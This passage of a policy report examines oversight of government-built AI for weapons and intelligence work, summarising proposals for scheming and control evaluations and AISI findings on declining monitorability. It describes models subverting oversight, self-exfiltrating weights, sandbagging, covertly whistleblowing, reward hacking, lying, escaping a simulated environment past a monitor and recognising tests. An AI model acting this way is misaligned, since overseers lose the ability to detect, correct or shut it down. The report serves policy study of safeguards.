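Even less is known about nuclear work. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's warheads, had bought American computer chips for years despite a US export ban. The purchases show that it wanted modern computing hardware, but they are not evidence that it has trained a language model on weapons data.

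### Chinese rules for AI services and the army

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Some providers must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. The measures exclude companies, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. They would therefore not cover a military institute that keeps a model on its own network, even without a specific military exemption. The EU's AI Act reaches a similar result by excluding military purposes by name.

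Other Chinese laws explicitly leave military matters to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces and is led by Xi Jinping. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires the commission to write separate rules for military data, and the Cybersecurity Law does the same for military networks. The commission may have detailed internal rules for testing language models. Few of its technical rules are public, so the lack of published testing rules is little evidence of how carefully the army tests.

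The commission has its own auditors and discipline inspectors. They could be quite independent of a particular institute, and commanders have good reason to want to know whether a model is unreliable. But the Academy of Military Science answers to the same commission, so these officials are still in the same chain of command as the builder. No known Chinese law gives a civilian regulator, a court or an outside researcher the right to examine a military model.

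### Rights to examine a model from outside

The table shows the main bodies that could examine a model in each country, and what they can demand without the builder's consent.

| Body | Outside the builder's chain of command? | Right to examine a model |
|---|---|---|
| Israel: State Comptroller | yes | can audit the army and demand documents; access to the model itself is untested |
| Israel: internal privacy inspector | no | can supervise the army's use of personal data |
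| Britain: Investigatory Powers Commissioner | yes | access to systems used for surveillance |
| Britain: Intelligence and Security Committee | yes | information from the agencies, unless a minister refuses |
| Britain: AI Security Institute | yes, for defence and intelligence models | none without an invitation |
| Britain: Responsible AI Senior Officer | no | depends on powers inside the organisation |
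| China: Central Military Commission's auditors | no | probable, but the rules are secret |

Of the three countries, Britain gives outside bodies the clearest right to inspect these models, but that right depends on the data used to train them. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner could probably inspect a model that GCHQ had trained on intercepted calls. The commissioner would have no grounds to request a model that the Atomic Weapons Establishment had trained on its own design reports, because no surveillance would be involved, even though a leak from that model could do more harm. The civilian nuclear regulator can enter the establishment's sites and prohibit dangerous work there. It might therefore question a model that helped set limits for handling plutonium, but it regulates site safety, not warhead design.

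## Proposals for testing and overseeing government-built AI

Several proposals from 2025 would base oversight on what a model can do and how it behaves, rather than on its training data or the site where people use it. Some call for specific tests, while others would create new reviewers or give existing staff the power to stop work.

### Scheming and the Pentagon's own principles

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests frontier models for scheming, published a memorandum in October 2025 for the officials who write AI rules for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The White House's AI Action Plan had told them to revise those rules. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) starts from two existing Pentagon principles, that AI should be reliable and governable, rather than proposing new ones. A reliable system dependably does its job and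 avoids doing undesirable things, and operators can switch off a governable one if they need to.

Nobody can rely on a model that schemes by hiding its aims, because it may behave well only while it expects someone to check. Operators also can't switch off a model for behaviour they haven't noticed.

A model can have a hidden conflict with its user even when its training worked as the developer intended. For example, a company may train its model to protect privacy and avoid helping with weapons, and a laboratory may then use that model for weapons research. Pistillo and Stix warn that such a model might secretly pass information to the press or to company staff without clearances. Most of their evidence comes from simulations, many of which deliberately gave the model a conflicting goal. Still, a laboratory that adapts a commercial model would be unwise to assume that the vendor's good results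 will carry over to weapons work.

### Eight tests and a second line of defence

The memorandum asks agencies to run at least eight evaluations. The last column gives an example of what each behaviour could mean in a weapons laboratory.

| Evaluation | Measures whether the model tries to | Possible result in a weapons laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight subversion | disable the means of supervising it | staff lose track of what it told whom |
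| Self-exfiltration | copy what it believes are its weights elsewhere | weapons data leave with the weights |
| Sandbagging | do worse than it could on purpose | NNSA underestimates its hacking ability |
| Sabotage | undermine a task or system | a part design contains a deliberate flaw |
| Covert whistleblowing | report information without telling its user | secrets reach people without clearances |
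| Reward hacking | exploit the measure used to judge it | a design scores well but would not work |
| Covert privilege escalation | secretly use a restricted tool | a user gets answers from forbidden files |
| Intentional lying | misstate facts, including its own actions | engineers trust a false account of a test |

These evaluations can give an agency a reason to distrust a model, but they cannot prove that the model is trustworthy. Pistillo and Stix compare them to a background check, since no known test can guarantee that a model will behave as intended.

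They therefore also want agencies to test the controls around the model, such as monitoring its reasoning, requiring a person to approve important actions and limiting its access to sensitive resources. In these "control evaluations", testers try to defeat the controls as a hostile model might. The results mean little unless the testers are at least as good at defeating the controls as the model is, and the controls work as well in daily use as in the test. Weapons laboratories would need to find out how well their defences against outsiders contain a model already inside the laboratory.

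### Limits set before testing

The Pentagon already tests equipment first in a controlled setting and then in realistic conditions. Pistillo and Stix propose adding their evaluations to both stages. A model that did well in the first stage would begin the second with low-stakes work on unclassified files, such as automating documents, and gradually get more access. If a monitor flagged a suspicious answer, testers could record the situation and rerun it thousands of times in the controlled setting to see what the model might have done next.

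Before any of this, the agency would write down how often the model may fail, how many tests to run and how much access the testers need. The acceptable failure rate would depend on the circumstances, and for warfighting it might be zero. Deception is less worrying when testers have given the model a conflicting goal and pushed it to pursue that goal than when the model develops such a goal by itself.

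A plan can set a limit of zero for scheming, but no number of passed tests can prove that a model meets it. Pistillo and Stix accept that nobody can yet set a precise threshold for scheming, and would use the limits to identify clearly intolerable results. Even rough limits would fill a gap in NSPM-11, whose public text doesn't specify any test result that would require a project to stop.

The memorandum suggests that agencies that cannot wait for new rules use contracts to require testing. In mid-2025 the Pentagon hired OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI through "other transaction" agreements, which are flexible contracts for prototypes. An agency could make good evaluation results a condition for the production contract that follows. The Energy Department can use such agreements too. But Chandler had no vendor, so NNSA would have to require the tests in the laboratories' operating contracts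 or count them in the yearly grades it gives their contractors.

Apollo does this kind of testing and would presumably benefit if agencies required it. But its case has become stronger, because models at Anthropic and in British government tests have since taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

### Frontier models are becoming harder to monitor

Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they act. Developers often have a second AI system check this reasoning and the record of the model's actions, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). A model is "monitorable" to the extent that such checks catch its misbehavior. Many of these techniques are new, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says their limits are poorly understood.

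*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI oversight might weaken. Much of this was happening by December, when Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

The Chinese news site Ifeng reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model could manage only six-minute problems. The more a model can do without written working, the less its written reasoning reveals. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.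 The report gives no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

AISI also measured how often models could leave a simulated closed environment without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. In the weakest environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45 per cent of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards off, but the model still refused in 64 per cent of its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. A weapons laboratory's network should be much harder to leave than this simulation, but the results are a concern for a laboratory that relies mainly on one model to watch another.

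Models' awareness of testing is a more direct problem for Apollo's evaluations, because a scheming model can hide its scheming more easily if it knows it is being tested. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs. Pistillo and Stix had already warned that realistic tests were hard to build and would need constant updating.

According to Ifeng, AISI still finds monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. The trend probably matters little for Chandler, whose likely base models are far less capable than the ones AISI tested. It could matter for Venado as soon as Los Alamos installs a newer model, since OpenAI promised the laboratory its latest ones.

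AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the August incident, a failure in its own work. It tightened internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed their design. By 1 October, about two months after reporting the incident, it had resumed most of its evaluations. This is a useful precedent for a government laboratory, although AISI had no weapons deadline to meet.

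### Seven features for a government AI project

Some risks now appear while a model is still in development, according to AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), so a test just before use may come too late. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposed checks throughout development for a much larger project than any at the weapons laboratories. The paper considers a scenario in which the US government takes control of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task. It draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and takes no position on whether the government should take control.

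The paper proposes seven safety features. The last column of the table below gives an estimate of what NNSA would need in order to adopt each one, given the powers the Secretary of Energy and Congress already have.

| Feature | What it would do | What NNSA would need |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | require reports on dangerous capabilities and protect staff who disagree | an order; Congress for stronger legal protection |
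| Pause protocols | let staff halt training and require proof of safety at each stage | an order and changes to contracts |
| Board oversight | let outside experts approve or refuse major steps | a new institution, created by Congress |
| Audit and risk monitoring | check the safety work and separately estimate the risk | an order for internal teams; Congress for a special inspector general |
| Verification project | develop ways to check that countries obey AI treaties | money for a project at an existing laboratory |
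| Geopolitics division | track rivals' progress and plan for crises | a new office in an existing department |
| Automated research plan | limit how far AI may speed up or direct AI research | an order |

Technical teams would report on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, whenever one appeared, and each time they increased "effective compute" by a set amount. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more computing. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, the strictest company framework was OpenAI's, which required new evaluations after every doubling. Chandler's extra training on public papers used too little computing to trigger a doubling rule, so the regular reports and the lists of capabilities would matter more for adapted models.

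Urgent warnings would go through a system like CRITIC, which carries critical intelligence to the President. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. An employee who disagreed with a safety decision could take the case to a panel, as Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff can, and could remain anonymous by having someone else present it.

The pause rules would let even a junior engineer stop a training run by contacting one designated person. That person would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The engineer might have to justify the halt within an hour. A longer pause would need more senior approval, and the board would make the final decision. Toyota similarly lets any worker stop the production line over a quality or safety problem.

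An insider could misuse this power to sabotage a project, which is one reason for requiring senior approval so quickly. The paper also considers a weaker rule, under which staff could only ask for a pause and reviewers would have to answer promptly. This rule might be enough for a text-only model like Chandler, but it would be riskier for a model that could attack other systems within minutes.

Except in emergencies, the project would have to pass checkpoints before and after initial training, before internal use, and before the model received any new access. At each checkpoint, the technical team would present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the next step is acceptably safe.

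The plan for automated research is relevant to NNSA's stated interest in "self-improving" models. The paper estimates that if AI made research 30 times faster, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review it, so it recommends a firm limit on the speed-up. NNSA could set such a limit without a new law, even if its loop of experiments and retraining is still slow enough for people to follow.

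### A board that could refuse permission

The proposed board would have civilian members with expertise in the catastrophic risks of AI. It is modelled mainly on the nuclear safety board, particularly in how the President and Senate would appoint members, but its powers would be closer to those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian power plants. The AI board would decide whether the project could train a model with more computing power than before or use it internally for certain kinds of research. Its members would have the same access as on-site contractors to data centres, information and staff. Other officials would still decide how to use AI against rivals, partly to keep the board from gaining too much power.

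The nuclear safety board also shows how oversight can weaken. It has only one member left, and the Energy Department has refused some of its requests. An AI board with binding powers might be harder to weaken this way. Work continues when an advisory board loses its quorum, but a project that needed the board's approval at each checkpoint would have to stop. A President who wanted the model would then have a strong reason to fill the empty seats, though perhaps with people likely to approve it.

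The weapons laboratories may not have enough advanced models to justify a full board yet. Congress could instead give the nuclear safety board a few AI specialists and authority over models wherever the laboratories run them. That would be cheaper and quicker, but the specialists would face the same dispute over access that the board does.

### Unlawful orders from those in command

Most of these measures are meant to protect the people in charge of a model from its mistakes and hidden aims. But a model that follows orders perfectly can also be dangerous if the people giving the orders want to misuse it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes this argument about police, intelligence services and armies. It points out that governments have depended on people who can refuse an order, and who may turn against leaders who do too much harm. Automating their work would weaken both checks.

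Hastings-Woodhouse says the government should plan for crises that include a group inside the project using AI to seize power. The proposed responses are emergency shutdowns and military intervention. At a weapons or security laboratory, a smaller abuse seems more likely, such as a manager using a hacking model to read a critic's messages. Secrecy would help the manager, because few people would know what the model could do.

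One remedy is to split authority so that nobody can both give a model sensitive orders and change the model or its records. One office could hold the weights, a second could approve sensitive uses and a third could keep the logs. Similarly, the weapons programme already requires a second person to be present with an unprotected nuclear explosive. The logs would help only if someone outside the chain of command could read them. An inspector general would be a natural choice, but the Secretary of Energy can withhold weapons data and intelligence from the department's inspector general, so Congress might have to exempt the logs from that power.

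Another remedy is to train models to refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues for designing AI agents to obey human laws. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones, according to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical review, explains that the idea draws on the law of agency. People who act for someone else must still obey the law, which makes it harder for an employer to profit from a crime by having an employee commit it. Without a similar duty for AI, an official could get around the law by replacing staff with software. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recommends verifying that agents will obey the law before giving them government power.

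This is compatible in principle with the Pentagon's demand that vendors allow all lawful uses, since the model would refuse only unlawful ones. But a model could misjudge the law and block a legitimate operation, or government lawyers might approve an order in a secret opinion that the model had no access to. A narrow rule would reduce these problems by having the model refuse only clearly illegal orders and send doubtful ones to a lawyer outside the chain of command.

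A model should also refuse openly. If it secretly reported its user to a newspaper, it would fail Apollo's test for covert whistleblowing, and no laboratory could trust it with weapons data. Further training can remove even a well-designed refusal, so training models to refuse works best where no single official controls the weights.

### How safe is safe enough

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) of the AI Now Institute object to letting AI companies and AI safety organisations decide what counts as safe. They say military AI should meet the standards engineers already use where failures can kill people. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr argued that in a democracy, experts measure a risk and the public, through its institutions, decides how much of it to accept. He suggested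 limiting deaths from nuclear power to about 100 a year per million people, which he considered similar to the risks of everyday life.

Khlaaf and West say that AI companies have kept the vocabulary of safety engineering but changed its meaning. In engineering, a safety case shows that a system meets an existing limit. They criticise Google DeepMind for using safety cases to set the limit. They also object to general benchmarks. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and do not certify vehicles in general. By the same reasoning, a high score on puzzles does not show that a model is fit for intelligence work or weapons development.

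The safety integrity level, an established scale, rates a protective system by how often it fails when needed. A system at level 1, the lowest, may fail in up to 10 per cent of cases, and one at level 4 in at most one in 10,000. In AISI's weakest simulated environment, the barriers and monitor together failed in 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts, so they would not reach even level 1. That environment was deliberately weak, but AI monitoring may still be far from what engineers expect of a protective system.

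Established standards work better for surrogate models and other tools with a defined job than for models that answer any question. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) find that certification procedures designed for conventional systems offer little guidance on measuring AI. Their paper is about AI that helps choose targets or use force, and one of their examples is a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Khlaaf and West could answer that the military should not use a model where mistakes can kill if nobody can define its job well enough to test it.

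They are less persuasive when they dismiss as speculative the concern that models may undermine their own safeguards. The incidents of 2026 were real, and conventional failure analysis is not designed for a component that may behave differently when it recognises a test. A laboratory could use Apollo's evaluations to look for such behaviour and still require the physical and software barriers around the model to meet an established standard.

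The two papers also disagree about who should set acceptable failure rates. Pistillo and Stix would leave this to the agency that wants the model, whereas Khlaaf and West want public deliberation. Secrecy need not prevent public deliberation. The Energy Department publishes its limits for accidental detonation without revealing how any warhead meets them. Congress could set a public limit for failures of the barriers around a secret model and let cleared testers check whether it is met.

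### Rivals, secrets and command authority

The most common objection is that safeguards would slow the United States while its rivals continued. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that policymakers may resist acting alone for fear of losing an advantage. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that following the proposed rules would probably delay AGI until research improved, because nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025.

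Khlaaf and West reply that the United States developed its nuclear risk standards during an arms race with the Soviet Union, and that rushed AI systems would have weaknesses that adversaries could exploit. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that some Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution on inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress, and proposes keeping the people who track rivals separate from those who build the AI.

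The objection that testing takes too long is weaker for the weapons laboratories, because modernising a warhead takes more than a decade and a few months of testing would make little difference. Delay matters more for an intelligence agency whose model finds software flaws that an enemy might exploit next week. A reasonable compromise would be to let a small team at the agency use the model defensively after short tests, and to expand access only after fuller ones.

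Many tests for deception and sabotage require no knowledge of weapons, so outside experts could write them and cleared laboratory staff could run them on the classified model. Only approved scores would leave the building. This would limit the number of outsiders with access to secrets, which security officials might object to because each additional clearance carries some risk. A few outsiders would still need full access to check that staff had run the tests honestly, since the laboratory would control the evidence. The nuclear safety board's staff have worked with such access for decades.

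Test results can be sensitive too, because a record of what a hacking model can do would help an enemy prepare. The laboratory could classify the questions and scores and publish only whether the model passed an independent team's test. An enemy might learn something even from a published failure, so in some cases the result should go only to Congress. Skipping the test would leave the dangerous ability in place and the laboratory's own leaders less informed about it.

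The hardest objection is legal, because the President commands the armed forces and a board that could forbid the use of a model might interfere with a lawful order in an emergency. The Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on independent agencies also suggests that a President might be able to dismiss the board's members. But Congress decides what the laboratories may spend money on, and it could make the board's approval a condition of paying for training or for new access to other systems. The board would have no say over military operations. For emergencies, the law could let the President override a refusal in writing, provided the congressional committees receive the reasons within days.
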